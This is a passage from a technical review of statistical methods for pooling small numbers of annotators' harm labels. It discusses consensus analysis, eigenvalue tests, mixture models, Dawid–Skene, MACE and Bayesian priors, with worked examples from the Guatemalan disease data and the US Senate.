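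Weller showed that the model estimates different competences, sometimes very different ones, for people who are equally competent. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (2013) later offered a test of whether the estimates vary more than they would if everyone were equally competent, with cut-offs for datasets of various sizes. If the estimates don't vary more than that, there is no good reason to analyse individual differences or to weight annotators differently.

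For three annotators and a yes-or-no question with even prior odds, weights change the label only when one annotator's weight exceeds the other two's combined. This can improve accuracy. If the true competences are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, following the best annotator gives 95% correct labels and a majority vote gives 92%. But that gain is three percentage points, while the loss in the example of A, B and C was nine. Equal weights are therefore safer until the annotators have shared several hundred items or the differences between them pass the test. With 1,000 shared items, the standard error falls to 0.03 and chance matters little, though annotators who confer can still look like experts.

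### How many items, and which ones?

Weller advises using at least 20 questions. Gatewood (2014), in *Consensus Analysis's Undiscussed Sampling Issue*, calculated how many questions are needed for a corrected match of 0.25 between two people to be statistically significant. It takes 53 yes-or-no questions, 30 questions with three possible answers, or 20 with five. The number falls because people who guess match less often when there are more possible answers. For ratings, it takes 45 questions.

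Gatewood considers these numbers too conservative because an analysis normally averages over many pairs of people. Simulations with 30 respondents, each of whom knew half of the answers, suggested that about 30 questions are enough. The estimate of average competence was accurate even with six questions, but the individual estimates varied widely and became steadier as questions were added. The eigenvalue ratio rose almost in proportion to the number of questions, even though the simulated consensus stayed the same. A short batch of questions can therefore fail the eigenvalue check even when a single norm exists.

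Three annotators form only three pairs, compared with 435 for thirty respondents, so averaging across pairs helps a small pool very little. Gatewood's figure of 53 is therefore probably the better guide here, but even that is only enough to show that two people agree more than they would by chance, not which of them knows more.

Weller also recommends that each answer category contain between 30% and 70% of the items. The formula for corrected matches doesn't need this balance if annotators guess evenly, but if they tend to answer "not harmful", their matches are inflated when nearly everything is harmless. The covariance method removes that bias, but its signal weakens as harmful items become rarer. For two unbiased annotators with a competence of 0.5, the expected covariance is twice its standard error after roughly 64 items if half are harmful, 350 if 10% are, and 270,000 if 0.29% are,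 as on Twitter. At that rate, a random batch of 40 tweets would usually contain no hateful tweets.

A team can avoid this problem by estimating competence on a separate, balanced batch, using keywords or community reports to find likely harmful items. It should then use the main collection's own base rate when labelling that collection. The risk is that keywords find obvious cases. Annotators who all recognise a slur may know much less about veiled threats, so the competence estimated from the batch would be too high for the rest of the collection.

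### More items or more labels per item?

A team with a budget for 3,000 labels could label 3,000 items once each or 1,000 items three times each. Most research on this trade-off is about which option better shows that one AI model outperforms another. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted a simulator to seven datasets, including collections of toxic and offensive posts. They created a model that answers as the human raters do and a slightly distorted copy, then measured how often a statistical test detected the difference.

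Five to ten ratings per item were too few for many of the measures tested. With 1,000 items, the test needed at least 25 raters per item to detect a difference in the models' average error. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) extended the method to categorical answers. For every dataset, at least one measure needed no more than 1,000 ratings in total, but the design that needed the fewest ratings almost always had more than ten per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) report that extra items help more when the comparison is with the majority vote, and extra raters help more when it is with the full range of opinion.

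A team with three annotators can't follow the advice to collect more than ten ratings per item. It can collect one, two or three, and the evidence leans towards rating more items fewer times. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that studies with one rating per document gave more stable results than studies with two ratings for half as many documents.

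Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, studied panels of three annotators who labelled emotions in conversations. They predicted one annotator's label from the others' labels for the same utterance. Adding a second of these labels reduced the prediction error by only 32% to 38% as much as adding the first. In a separate test, they predicted the labels of the next utterance. Spreading a fixed number of labels over all utterances worked better than giving three labels to some and none to the rest in all 15 comparisons, 14 of them significantly. This result is not very surprising, because the second design left some utterances unlabelled. Emotions may also behave differently from harm norms.

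Homan and colleagues also treated every rating as if it came from a different person, whereas in a pool of three the same people rate many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. One of their datasets has comments in batches of 20, with the same people rating a whole batch. Detecting a distorted model by its accuracy took 500 ratings when the simulation ignored who had rated what, and 2,500 when it kept each batch's raters together.

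The effect was similar in DICES, where 123 people rated all 350 conversations. With a smaller distortion, the simulation needed 25,000 ratings if it ignored the raters' identities, but 50,000 were not enough when it tracked them. Three annotators who give 3,000 labels therefore supply much less evidence about their community than 3,000 people giving one label each, however the team divides the items.

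### Full and partial overlap

A team can also vary the number of labels per item within one collection. The table compares four ways for three annotators to label 1,000 items each. Each annotator has a competence of 0.5, half of the items are harmful, and a coin toss decides ties.

| Layout | Items covered | Items shared by each pair | Standard error of a corrected match | Labels expected to be right |
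|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone labels everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 84% |
| Two people per item, in rotation | 1,500 | 500 | 0.04 | 75% |
| 200 items for everyone, the rest for one person each | 2,600 | 200 | 0.07 | 76% |
| No overlap | 3,000 | 0 | Cannot be estimated | 75% |

Two labels per item are no more accurate than one, because ties cancel the benefit. But the second label helps the team find likely errors, since 90% of the labels are right when the two annotators agree and only half are right when they disagree. If no item is labeled by more than one person, the team can't estimate the annotators' competence or detect a careless one.

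The layout with 200 shared items is a reasonable compromise for training a classifier, which needs many examples. The Punjabi song dataset has roughly this layout. For a test set, full overlap is worth having fewer items, because each wrong label lowers the score of a model that answers correctly. These comparisons are based only on arithmetic. Pandita and colleagues did not simulate layouts with partial overlap, and they say their methods may need adapting for such layouts.

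The shared items have to be typical of the collection. If annotators give second opinions only on difficult posts, they will agree less often than they would on typical posts, and the model will underestimate their reliability.

The pattern of shared items also matters. If A shares items with B, and B with C, but A and C share none, there are two equations for three competences and no unique solution. Four annotators have the same problem if they form a ring, where A shares items with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A, even though there are four pairs. If every corrected match is 0.32, all four annotators might have a competence of about 0.57, but A and C might equally have 0.8 and B and D 0.4, or the reverse. A batch shared by A and C would distinguish these cases, because their corrected match would be about 0.32 in the first, 0.64 in the second and 0.16 in the third.

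## How can one shared norm be told from several norms or none?

Estimates of competence and pool size assume that the community has a single answer key. If older and younger residents of a town have different harm norms, a consensus model will still produce one key, which may describe neither group. A team has to check whether its annotators share a norm before trusting the key.

### The usual test

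A single answer key should leave one dominant pattern of agreement among the annotators, which is what the eigenvalue ratio measures.

Romney and colleagues required the first pattern to explain "several times" as much variance as the second, with the remaining ones small and shrinking slowly. They also required every annotator to have a positive value on the first pattern, because that value estimates their competence, which can't be negative. A clearly negative value means that an annotator consistently contradicts the inferred key.

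Later researchers took "several times" to mean that the first eigenvalue should be at least three times the second. Mueller and Veinott (2008), in *Cultural Mixture Modeling*, list this among the method's rules of thumb. The threshold of three is a convention and does not follow from the model. Aunger points to a study, co-written by Romney, that claimed consensus with ratios of around 2.5. *Romney*, a software package for consensus analysis, requires only a "much larger" first eigenvalue and mostly positive competences. Gatewood's simulations showed that the ratio also rises with the number of questions, so a ratio of three is weaker evidence of consensus with 200 questions than with 20.

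### Diseases and remedies in Guatemala

Susan Weller asked 24 women in a Guatemalan town of 21,000 people to sort 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious. All but one of the women also sorted the diseases by whether they need a "hot" or a "cold" remedy, a distinction that goes back to the ancient Greek theory of bodily humours. Many writers had assumed that people in Latin America share these hot-cold beliefs. Romney and colleagues applied the consensus model to both sets of answers.

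| | Contagious or not | Hot or cold remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Women who answered | 24 | 23 |
| Variance explained by the first four patterns | 69%, 8%, 5%, 3% | 23%, 20%, 10%, 10% |
| First eigenvalue divided by second | 8.6 | 1.15 |
| Women with negative values | 0 | 11 |
| Average correlation between two women | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Diseases on which all agreed | 9 | 0 |

The answers about contagion pass easily. The women's average competence was 0.82, and the model classified every disease with a probability above 0.9999.

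That certainty is hard to believe for tonsillitis, which 14 women called contagious and ten did not. With a competence of 0.82, each answer multiplies or divides the odds that a disease is contagious by about ten, so a lead of four votes gives odds of 10,000 to 1. But that competence also implies that each woman is right 91% of the time, in which case ten or more of the 24 would be wrong about only around one disease in 50,000. Tonsillitis must have been harder than the other diseases, or the women held two views of it. A domain can pass the test and still contain items without a consensus.

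The answers about remedies fail both tests. On 13 of the 27 diseases, the women split almost evenly, with 10 to 13 on each side. To check whether there were two cultures, Romney and colleagues separately analysed the 12 women with positive values. The first two patterns were again nearly equal, at 24% and 22%, and some values were negative. The researchers concluded that the women did not share a coherent set of beliefs about remedies.

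### A ratio of 25 to 1 in the US Senate

Mueller and Veinott show that a high ratio alone doesn't establish a consensus. They analysed 19 US Senate votes from 2005 and 2006 that the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, considered important to its members. The first pattern explained 92% of the variance, 25 times as much as the second. That ratio alone would suggest a strong consensus on labour issues, but more than half of the senators had negative competences.

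Two groups with opposite answer keys produce exactly this result. Suppose the keys differ on every item and everyone has a competence of 0.8. The corrected match is then 0.64 for two people in the same group and −0.64 for two people in different groups. Giving everyone in one group a value of 0.8 and everyone in the other −0.8 reproduces the whole table, so there is no second pattern, and the ratio is huge because the groups are polarised.

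Mueller and Veinott used a mixture model to find the groups. This kind of model assumes the data combine answers from several groups with different beliefs. The analyst chooses the number of groups, and the program assigns people to them at random. It then calculates each group's most likely answers, moves each person to the group that fits best, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Some random starts can lead to a poor solution, so the program runs the procedure from several.

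For the Senate, Mueller and Veinott assumed that a senator departs from the group's position on about 5% of votes. Each departure makes membership 0.95/0.05 = 19 times less likely. If a senator's record differs from one group's key on two votes and from another's on five, the senator is $19^3$, or about 6,900, times more likely to belong to the first group, assuming the groups are the same size.

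Adding groups never makes the fit worse, so the analyst needs a penalty for complexity. Mueller and Veinott used the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes each added parameter. Each extra group added 19 parameters, one per vote, and the score was best with four groups of senators. Two groups were entirely Republican, with 39 and 15 members, one had 30 Democrats, and the last had 14 Democrats, an independent and a Republican. The program did not use party membership to form the groups. Dividing the senators by party in advance would have missed that the two Republican groups differed on three votes and the two Democratic groups on five.

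### The Guatemalan data again

Mueller and Veinott then applied a mixture model to Weller's data. One group fitted the contagion data best, as in the 1986 analysis, but two groups fitted the remedy data best.

The groups gave similar answers about 13 diseases and disagreed about the other 14. Among these 14, one group tended to prescribe hot remedies for contagious diseases and cold remedies for the rest (the correlation between contagion and remedy judgments was 0.79). The other group did the reverse (−0.85). For the 13 diseases they agreed on, neither group's remedies were significantly related to contagion. Group membership was also related to the women's age and number of children.

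These correlations are good evidence that the groups reflect something real, because the program sorted the women using only their answers about remedies. The two correlations are not independent, though, because on diseases chosen for the groups' disagreement, a rule that fits one group will tend to fit the other in reverse. A simple misunderstanding of "hot" and "cold" is unlikely to explain the groups' disagreement, since it would have reversed the answers on all 27 diseases.

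The reanalysis does not quite refute Romney and colleagues. For these data, Mueller and Veinott used a version of their model that gives each group only a tendency on each item. If 60% of a group prescribe a hot remedy for hepatitis, the model records 60% and does not assume that the group shares an answer. Two groups can therefore lean different ways without strong agreement within either one. That may be why the 12 women whom Romney and colleagues examined separately still failed the test. The reanalysis suggests that the women's disagreements had a structure that the eigenvalue test could not describe, but it does not show that the town had two firmly shared theories of remedies.

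### When two norms pass as one

The Senate would have failed the full test because of its negative competences. Two norms that mostly agree can pass it. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, derive an equation that explains why:

$$\rho(X_i,X_j)=\rho(X_i,T_i)\;\rho(X_j,T_j)\;\rho(T_i,T_j).$$

The correlation between the answers of annotators $i$ and $j$ is the product of three correlations. Two are between each annotator's answers and the key of their own group. The third is between the two groups' keys, and it equals 1 if both annotators belong to the same group.

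The same logic applies to yes-or-no labels. If two keys give the same answer on a share $s$ of the items, the corrected match between members of different groups is $D_iD_j(2s-1)$. The table applies this formula to 12 annotators, each with a competence of 0.8 in their own group's norm. It assumes enough items that chance has no effect, and the competences are approximate.

| Items on which the keys agree | Groups of six and six: ratio | Apparent competence | Groups of nine and three: ratio | Apparent competence of the three |
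|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No second pattern | 0.8 and −0.8 | No second pattern | −0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | Not determined | 3 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.7 for everyone | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.8 for everyone | 12.7 | 0.7 |

In the last row, the pool passes easily even when it is divided in half. Harm labels are likely to look like this, because most norms agree about ordinary small talk and explicit threats. Saakyan and colleagues also found that cultures disagreed on only a small share of items. A team most needs local labels for the disputed items, and a high ratio over the whole collection shows little about them.

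A team can make the test more sensitive by running it separately on subjects where norms may differ, such as religion or gender. It should choose items by subject and not by how people answered, because picking the items on which annotators disagreed would lower the ratio even if they shared one norm and had only made mistakes.

### Models with several answer keys

In 2012, Anders and Batchelder published a consensus model for yes-or-no questions that allows several answer keys, and the 2014 paper extends the idea to continuous ratings. Each annotator belongs to one group, which the model infers, and each group has its own key. Competence means knowing the key of one's own group, so an annotator who scores as incompetent under the basic model may be a competent member of a different group.

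In the version for ratings, annotator $i$ forms a private impression of item $k$, which is the group's value plus a random error:

$$Y_{ik}=T_{\Omega_i k}+\epsilon_{ik}.$$

Here $\Omega_i$ is the annotator's group and $T_{\Omega_i k}$ is that group's value for the item. The error tends to be smaller for competent annotators and easy items. The annotator then turns the impression into a rating, $X_{ik}=a_iY_{ik}+b_i$, where $b_i$ shifts all of that person's ratings up or down and $a_i$ spreads them out or compresses them. The model can therefore put two people in the same group even if one rates more strictly.

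The analyst has to choose the number of groups, and Anders and colleagues recommend a check by simulation:

1. Fit the model with one group, then with two, and so on.
2. Use each fitted model to generate 500 artificial datasets.
3. Calculate the eigenvalues of the artificial data and plot them against those of the real data.
4. Keep the smallest number of groups whose artificial eigenvalues follow the real ones.

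They tried this on simulated ratings of 30 items by 60 people in three groups of 20. A one-group model reproduced only the first large eigenvalue, and a two-group model reproduced two. A three-group model reproduced the full pattern and assigned all 60 people to the correct groups. When they allowed a fourth group, it stayed empty. They also looked at real data from 18 students who had estimated the probability of 30 future events. Those data had one dominant eigenvalue, so they fitted a one-group model.

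This check replaces the fixed threshold of three with a comparison suited to the data. The analyst still has to judge by eye whether the two sets of eigenvalues match. Anders and colleagues note that an extra group may not produce a visible eigenvalue if it is small or its key closely resembles the main one. Like the ordinary test, the check can therefore miss separate norms that mostly agree.

In other simulations, the model recovered groups with as few as six members when they answered 30 items, or 25 members when they answered nine items. These cases were favourable because the model had generated the data, so its assumptions were true. Weller's 2007 guide, which draws on applied work, warns about subgroups with fewer than 20 members.

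*Consensus Analysis for Populations With Latent Subgroups* (Anders, Alario and Batchelder) describes CCTpack, software that fits such models to yes-or-no answers, ordered scales and continuous ratings. The model in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* also infers the number of groups, along with each group's answer key.

### Measuring how well a key predicts the answers

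An eigenvalue ratio is hard to interpret, because nobody can say how much better a ratio of six is than a ratio of four. Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, propose measuring how much better the answer key and the annotators' competences predict people's answers than guessing does. The general formula for a proportional reduction in error is

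$$\text{PRE}=\frac{E_{\text{guess}}-E_{\text{key}}}{E_{\text{guess}}},$$

where $E$ is the number of wrong predictions. A value of 0 means that the key is no better than guessing, and 1 means that it predicts every answer.

The published counts for the Guatemalan diseases allow a simplified version, which uses the majority's answer as the key and ignores competences. On contagion, the key wrongly predicts 67 of the women's 648 answers. Coin tosses would get about 324 wrong, so the key reduces errors by 79%. On remedies, the key wrongly predicts 214 of 621 answers, and coin tosses would get about 310 wrong, so the reduction is 31%.

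These percentages are easier to understand than ratios of 8.6 and 1.15, but not all of the 31% reflects agreement. If 23 people answered at random, a key made from their majority answers would still reduce errors by about 17%, because a majority always includes more than half of the answers. The rest of the reduction on remedies comes from diseases such as flu, on which 22 of the 23 women agreed. A moderate reduction doesn't show whether a group has two norms or one weak one.

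The built-in advantage is much larger in a small pool. When three people answer a yes-or-no question at random, all three agree a quarter of the time, and otherwise one is outvoted. The majority then mispredicts only a quarter of the answers, which is a 50% reduction even though no shared norm exists. A team with three annotators should instead predict each person's answers from the other two, on the items where those two agree. If people answered at random, that reduction would average zero.

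The comparison with coin tosses also flatters a key when harm is rare, because predicting "not harmful" every time would easily beat them.

### What three or four annotators can reveal

With three annotators, estimating the three competences uses all three equations, leaving none to test the fit. Suppose A, B and C follow three different norms, each with a competence of 0.8, and any two of the norms agree on 75% of the items. All three corrected matches are then 0.32, and the model gives each annotator a competence of $\sqrt{0.32}=0.57$. The model fits perfectly, because three people who share one norm and each have a competence of 0.57 would produce the same corrected matches.

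An impossible estimate can still reveal a problem. If A has a corrected match of 0.56 with both B and C, but B and C have a corrected match of only 0.20 with each other, the model estimates A's competence at 1.25. Competence is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so either chance has distorted the matches or the model is wrong. Estimates within the possible range do not show that the model is right.

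Four annotators leave two spare equations. If all four share one key, then

$$M^*_{AB}M^*_{CD}=M^*_{AC}M^*_{BD}=M^*_{AD}M^*_{BC},$$

because each product equals $D_AD_BD_CD_D$. A team can check this by hand. Suppose A and B follow one norm, C and D follow another, the norms agree on 75% of the items, and everyone has a competence of 0.8. The three products are 0.41, 0.10 and 0.10. With about 25 shared items, the difference would be twice its standard error. If the norms agree on 90% of the items, it takes about 85.

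For the four students in the 1986 quiz, the products were 0.05, 0.01 and 0.07. With only 40 questions and two students who knew little, chance alone could explain those differences.

The check can't detect a second group with only one member. Suppose A, B and C share a norm and D follows another that agrees with it on 75% of the items. The corrected match between D and each of the others is $0.8\times0.8\times0.5=0.32$, and the corrected match between any two of the others is 0.64. All three products are 0.20, so the data fit a single key perfectly. The model gives D a competence of 0.4, the same as it would give someone who shared the norm but guessed on 60% of the items.

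Adding more majority members does not help, because D's matches with all of them shrink by the same factor. Only a negative competence would separate the two explanations, and D would have one only if the norms disagreed on more than half of the items. So a lone minority member in a pool will usually look like a careless annotator.

Having D label some items again can help. If D guesses afresh each time, a competence of 0.4 means giving the same answer on about 58% of repeated items. Someone who follows another norm with a competence of 0.8 would give the same answer on about 82%. An inconsistent annotator is probably careless or unsure, while a consistent one may have another norm or just a habit, such as always answering "harmful" when in doubt. To tell a norm from a habit, the team would have to ask D for reasons or find other people who might share D's norm.

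### Does consensus analysis idealise culture?

Besides finding unstable answer keys in the Ituri Forest, Aunger objects to consensus analysis as a form of idealism, meaning that it describes a group through a single set of beliefs that exists apart from its members. Such a description can match the full set of beliefs of almost no one in the group. With a competence of 0.82, each of the Guatemalan women would match the key on about 91% of the diseases. If their errors were spread evenly, only about two of the 24 women would match it on all 27 diseases.

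He also objects to equating culture with agreement. A new belief starts with one person, and he sees no principled reason why it should become cultural once 51%, 75% or 90% of people hold it. He would call any belief cultural if people learned it from others. People almost certainly learned their beliefs about hot and cold remedies from one another, yet those beliefs fail the eigenvalue test. Similarly, when judgments about harm fail the test, each annotator may still be reporting a standard learned from family or congregation rather than a personal opinion.

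Romney and Weller had partial answers. In their 1986 paper with Batchelder, they wrote that some data will not fit the model and gave the remedies data as an example, so the method does not impose a consensus on every domain. In 1999, Romney defended the method as a statistical model and demonstrated it with Weller's disease data. Weller and others have argued that the method is useful even without a consensus, because competence scores help researchers study how members of a group differ. Aunger replies that these scores compare people with an idealised group rather than with each other.

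Romney and co-authors made a stronger claim in 1996, which Aunger quotes, that the group's answers are a better estimate of what is in a person's mind than that person's own answers, because averages contain less error. This is reasonable if the person shares the group's beliefs and sometimes makes mistakes in answering. But if D follows a different norm, the average replaces D's view with someone else's. The argument therefore depends on the group having one norm, which has yet to be established.

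Aunger would describe a group by the distribution of its members' beliefs, reporting for instance that 14 of 24 women considered tonsillitis contagious. This is more informative than an answer key that lists only "contagious", and it leaves open whether the other ten women were mistaken. It still requires a larger sample, because three annotators can split only three to none or two to one.

He also argues that researchers need to know independently whether a belief is shared before they use the method. This seems too strong for a pool of 24, where the contagion and remedy data produced clearly different results. But it is right for a pool of three, whose matches can fit one norm perfectly even when the community has three norms. The team would need outside evidence that the community has one norm on the subject, for example from interviews or a short survey of people who are not annotators.

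## What do Bayesian annotator models add when the pool is small?

With three annotators, a consensus model gets just enough equations from their matches to reach a solution, and none are left to check it. Bayesian annotator models add outside information about the annotators through a prior. They also return a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of a single estimate. With few annotators, that range stays wide and the prior can determine the labels.

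### An error table for each annotator

Dawid and Skene's 1979 model gives every annotator a table of error rates. In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) call it the first statistical model of annotation they know of. For a yes-or-no question, each table needs only two numbers: how often the annotator flags harmful items and how often they flag harmless ones.

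| Annotator | Flags a harmful item | Flags a harmless item | "Harmful" changes the odds of harm by | "Not harmful" changes them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | × 3 | ÷ 7 |
| B | 60% | 5% | × 12 | ÷ 2.4 |

If half of the items are harmful, A labels about 80% of all items correctly and B about 78%, so the two would look almost the same on a single accuracy score. But A flags too many items and B too few, so a "harmful" label from B is much stronger evidence than one from A.

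Nobody gives the model these tables. It works them out along with the labels:

1. Take the majority vote as a provisional label for each item.
2. Compare each annotator's answers with the provisional labels to fill in the error tables, and estimate the base rate.
3. Use Bayes' rule and the tables to calculate a new probability of harm for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

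With more than two possible answers, the table has a row for each true class. A Tulu annotator might often confuse the two kinds of offensive comment but never mistake either for a comment in another language, and the model can learn this pattern.

### A true report or a habit

MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, describes annotators more simply. Hovy and colleagues introduced it in 2013, and Paun and colleagues think it may be the model that researchers apply most to language data. Each time annotator $j$ labels an item, one of two things happens. With probability $\theta_j$ the annotator reports the true label. Otherwise the annotator ignores the item and answers from a personal habit, choosing "harmful" with probability $\epsilon_j$. So

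$$P(\text{“harmful”}\mid\text{harmful})=\theta_j+(1-\theta_j)\,\epsilon_j,\qquad P(\text{“harmful”}\mid\text{not harmful})=(1-\theta_j)\,\epsilon_j.$$

These are the equations of the consensus model with response bias. Credibility in MACE is cultural competence in the consensus model, and the habit is the bias $g_i$ that Batchelder and Romney described in 1988. *Using a cognitive model to understand crowdsourced data from citizen scientists* (Thorpe, Kelly and colleagues, 2023) uses the same two steps, knowing and guessing, in a modern version of consensus theory.

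The two numbers in a yes-or-no error table also give a competence and a guessing habit. A's competence is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and A answers "harmful" on 0.3/0.4 = 75% of guesses. B's competence is 0.55, with "harmful" on only 11% of guesses. For yes-or-no labels, Dawid–Skene and MACE can therefore describe the same annotators, except that MACE cannot represent an annotator who is wrong more often than chance.

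Dawid–Skene estimates how common each class is from the labels, while the version of MACE that Paun and colleagues describe assumes that all classes are equally common, which is a poor assumption for most collections of harmful text. MACE's usual prior for credibility, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, gives a 41% chance that an annotator's credibility is below 0.1 or above 0.9. That may suit an anonymous crowd with some cheats in it, but not three people whom the team has trained.

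Paun and colleagues tested both models on *Phrase Detectives*, an online game in which players mark, among other things, whether a phrase in a text refers to something new. Seven players who had admitted to spamming still had a median accuracy of 55%, because the most common class is often right. Both models identified a typical spammer, who nearly always answered "new". Dawid–Skene estimated almost the same probabilities for this player's answers whatever the true class, so the answers hardly affected the labels, and MACE estimated the player's credibility as zero. Someone who answered "not harmful" to every tweet in an ordinary day's traffic would be right 99.7% of the time, but a model of this kind could still learn to give that person's answers almost no weight.

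### Counting what the model has to learn

A model with more parameters can describe annotators in more detail but needs more labels. The table shows the number of parameters for a pool of three annotators, excluding the answer key.

| Model | Yes-or-no question | Four possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus model without response bias | 3 | 3 |
| MACE, or consensus model with response bias | 6 | 12 |
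| Dawid–Skene, including base rates | 7 | 39 |
| Either of the last two, with a difficulty for each of 1,000 items | 1,000 more | 1,000 more |

Three annotators can label an item "harmful" or "not harmful" in eight combinations. The shares of items with each combination must add up to 100%, so they provide seven independent facts. Dawid–Skene has seven parameters and uses all of them. With two annotators, the model has five parameters but only three facts, so the labels can't determine the parameters however many items both people label. With four annotators, it has nine parameters and 15 facts, which leaves six for checking the fit.

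Rare classes make the problem harder. If 10% of 1,000 shared items are harmful, the model has only 100 items from which to estimate how often B misses harm. Even if the true labels were known, the estimate of 60% would have a standard error of five percentage points, compared with less than one for B's rate of false flags. With 40 shared items, about four would be harmful.

Item difficulties take the most data to estimate. Paun and colleagues could not fit models with item difficulty to *Phrase Detectives* because the data were too sparse, even though the average item had seven labels. Half of the players had labelled 13 items or fewer, so a pool of three people who each label thousands would provide far more labels per annotator. But three yes-or-no answers can only be unanimous or split two to one, which is very little evidence of how hard the item is.

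### Pulling estimates toward the average

Suppose C is right about four of the first ten items. Taken alone, that suggests an accuracy of 40%, but ten items are few, and trained annotators seldom do worse than a coin. A team that expects an accuracy of about 75% can express this as a Beta(15, 5) prior, which has the same effect as having already seen C give 15 right answers and five wrong ones. The new estimate is

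$$\frac{15+4}{15+5+10}=\frac{19}{30}\approx 0.63.$$

This is partial pooling. The estimate is a weighted average of the prior's 75% and C's 40%, and the prior gets two-thirds of the weight because it counts as 20 items while C has only ten. If C were right about 40 of 100 items, the estimate would be 46%, and with 400 of 1,000 it would be 41%. The uncertainty matters as much as the estimate. After ten items, C's accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 79%.

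In practice the team doesn't know that C was right four times. It knows only that C agreed with A and B on four items and disagreed with both on the other six. If A and B are each right 75% of the time, they are sometimes wrong together, and C then gets the item right by dissenting. A model that allows for this credits C with nearly five right answers instead of four, and its estimate settles at about 0.66. (This calculation keeps A and B fixed at 75% and starts from even odds. A full model would revise all three together.)

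Partial pooling protects a small pool against giving too much weight to an annotator who seems expert only by chance. In an earlier example, three equally competent annotators shared 40 items, and chance gave them estimated competences of 0.82, 0.49 and 0.31, so the first outvoted the other two. Converting these estimates into accuracies and combining them with the same Beta(15, 5) prior gives 0.86, 0.75 and 0.69. A "harmful" label from the first annotator then multiplies the odds that the item is harmful by 5.9, while "not harmful" labels from the other two together divide them by 6.4, so the majority narrowly wins.

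Hierarchical models estimate the prior from the annotators' labels instead of having the team choose it. Paun and colleagues fitted a hierarchical version of Dawid–Skene, in which the annotators' error tables vary around a typical table. The model pulls each table strongly toward the typical one if the annotators are alike, and only slightly if they differ a lot. On a small dataset with 177 items and 34 annotators, the hierarchical version predicted left-out labels better than a model that gave everyone the same table, which in turn did better than ordinary Dawid–Skene.

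Oravecz and colleagues built similar Bayesian consensus models. An annotator's ability and an item's difficulty together determine the chance that the annotator knows the answer, much as in Batchelder and Romney's formula with item easiness. The models can also include covariates, which are facts about the annotators or items that shift the prior. For example, a team might expect people who grew up in a town to know its norms better than newcomers do, then use the labels to revise that expectation.

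Three annotators are too few to estimate a prior from in this way. If competence is normally distributed, its true spread could be anywhere from half to six times the spread among the three. Covariates are also unreliable, because a trait unrelated to competence, such as shoe size, would have a correlation with it stronger than 0.7 in about half of all pools of three.

### Borrowing reliability or borrowing answers

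When each community has few annotators, a hierarchical model can share information across communities about how reliable annotators tend to be, while each community keeps its own answer key. *AfriGuard*, for example, employed three annotators in each of ten languages. Fitting the model to all 30 annotators would narrow the plausible range for the spread among them to between 0.8 and 1.3 times the observed spread.

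This kind of borrowing can also reveal when three annotators agree less than expected, which their labels alone can't show. If similar annotators elsewhere have competences around 0.8, their corrected matches should be about 0.64, so matches of only 0.32 in a new community would be low. Its annotators may know less or have unclear guidelines, but they may also follow different norms.

The annotators do have to be comparable. On *Phrase Detectives*, the hierarchical model labelled 89% of the items correctly, compared with 94% for ordinary Dawid–Skene. Paun and colleagues explain that a few very good players had done most of the labelling, and many much weaker players had done the rest. The model assumed a single population, so it pulled its estimates for both groups toward an average that fit neither. The same could happen if a team pools experienced moderators in one country with students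 in another.

A model can also borrow answers from neighbouring communities, by assuming that an item harmful in one community is probably harmful in the others. Suppose a community disagrees with its neighbours on 5% of 1,000 items, and the neighbours' answers are known. Three local annotators, each right 75% of the time, label every item. If they vote two to one against the neighbours' answer, the odds of a real difference triple from 1:19 to 3:19. That is a probability of only 14%, so the model keeps the neighbours' answer unless all three annotators disagree with it.

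| | Local majority vote | With the neighbours' key as prior |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels among 1,000 | 156 | 44 |
| Real local differences missed, out of 50 | 8 | 29 |
| False differences reported | 148 | 15 |

Borrowing the neighbours' answers removes nearly three-quarters of the errors, which is the usual measure of success, but it also erases more than half of the local differences that the team collected local labels to find. This happens even though the prior used the true rate of 5%. The majority vote isn't a good guide to the differences either, because most of those it reports are false. The team needs more annotators on the items where the local votes and the neighbours' key disagree, and it should publish the local answers separately from the pooled ones.

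*NUTMEG* (2025) presents a model that, like MACE, estimates each annotator's competence, but keeps separate answers for each subpopulation. The model avoids merging a minority's answers into the majority's, provided the team already knows which subpopulation each annotator belongs to.

### Changing the prior

A team can check how much its labels depend on the prior by fitting the model with several different priors. Suppose annotators A and B are equally reliable and disagree about a post, so their answers cancel, and annotator C, who was right about four of ten earlier items, calls it harmful. The table assumes even odds that the post is harmful before anyone labels it.

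| Prior for C's accuracy | Meaning | Estimated accuracy | Probability that the post is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | Any accuracy is equally likely | 0.42 | 42% |
| Beta(3, 1) | Around 75%, held weakly | 0.50 | 50% |
| Beta(15, 5) | Around 75%, held fairly firmly | 0.63 | 63% |
| Beta(75, 25) | Around 75%, held very firmly | 0.72 | 72% |

The label changes with the prior, although the annotators' answers are the same in every row. With the first prior, C's "harmful" even counts as evidence that the post is harmless. The team should count the items whose labels change across a reasonable set of priors and mark them as unresolved.

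The analysis should vary the assumed base rate too. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) found that the prior on the labels strongly affected how well the model's probabilities matched reality, and that no single choice worked for every dataset. The paper's method recalculates the labels in a separate step that treats all classes as equally likely, rather than estimating them jointly with everything else. For two-class harm labels, this assumes that half of the items are harmful, which overstates the probability of harm wherever harmful items are rarer.

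### Predicting answers about unseen items

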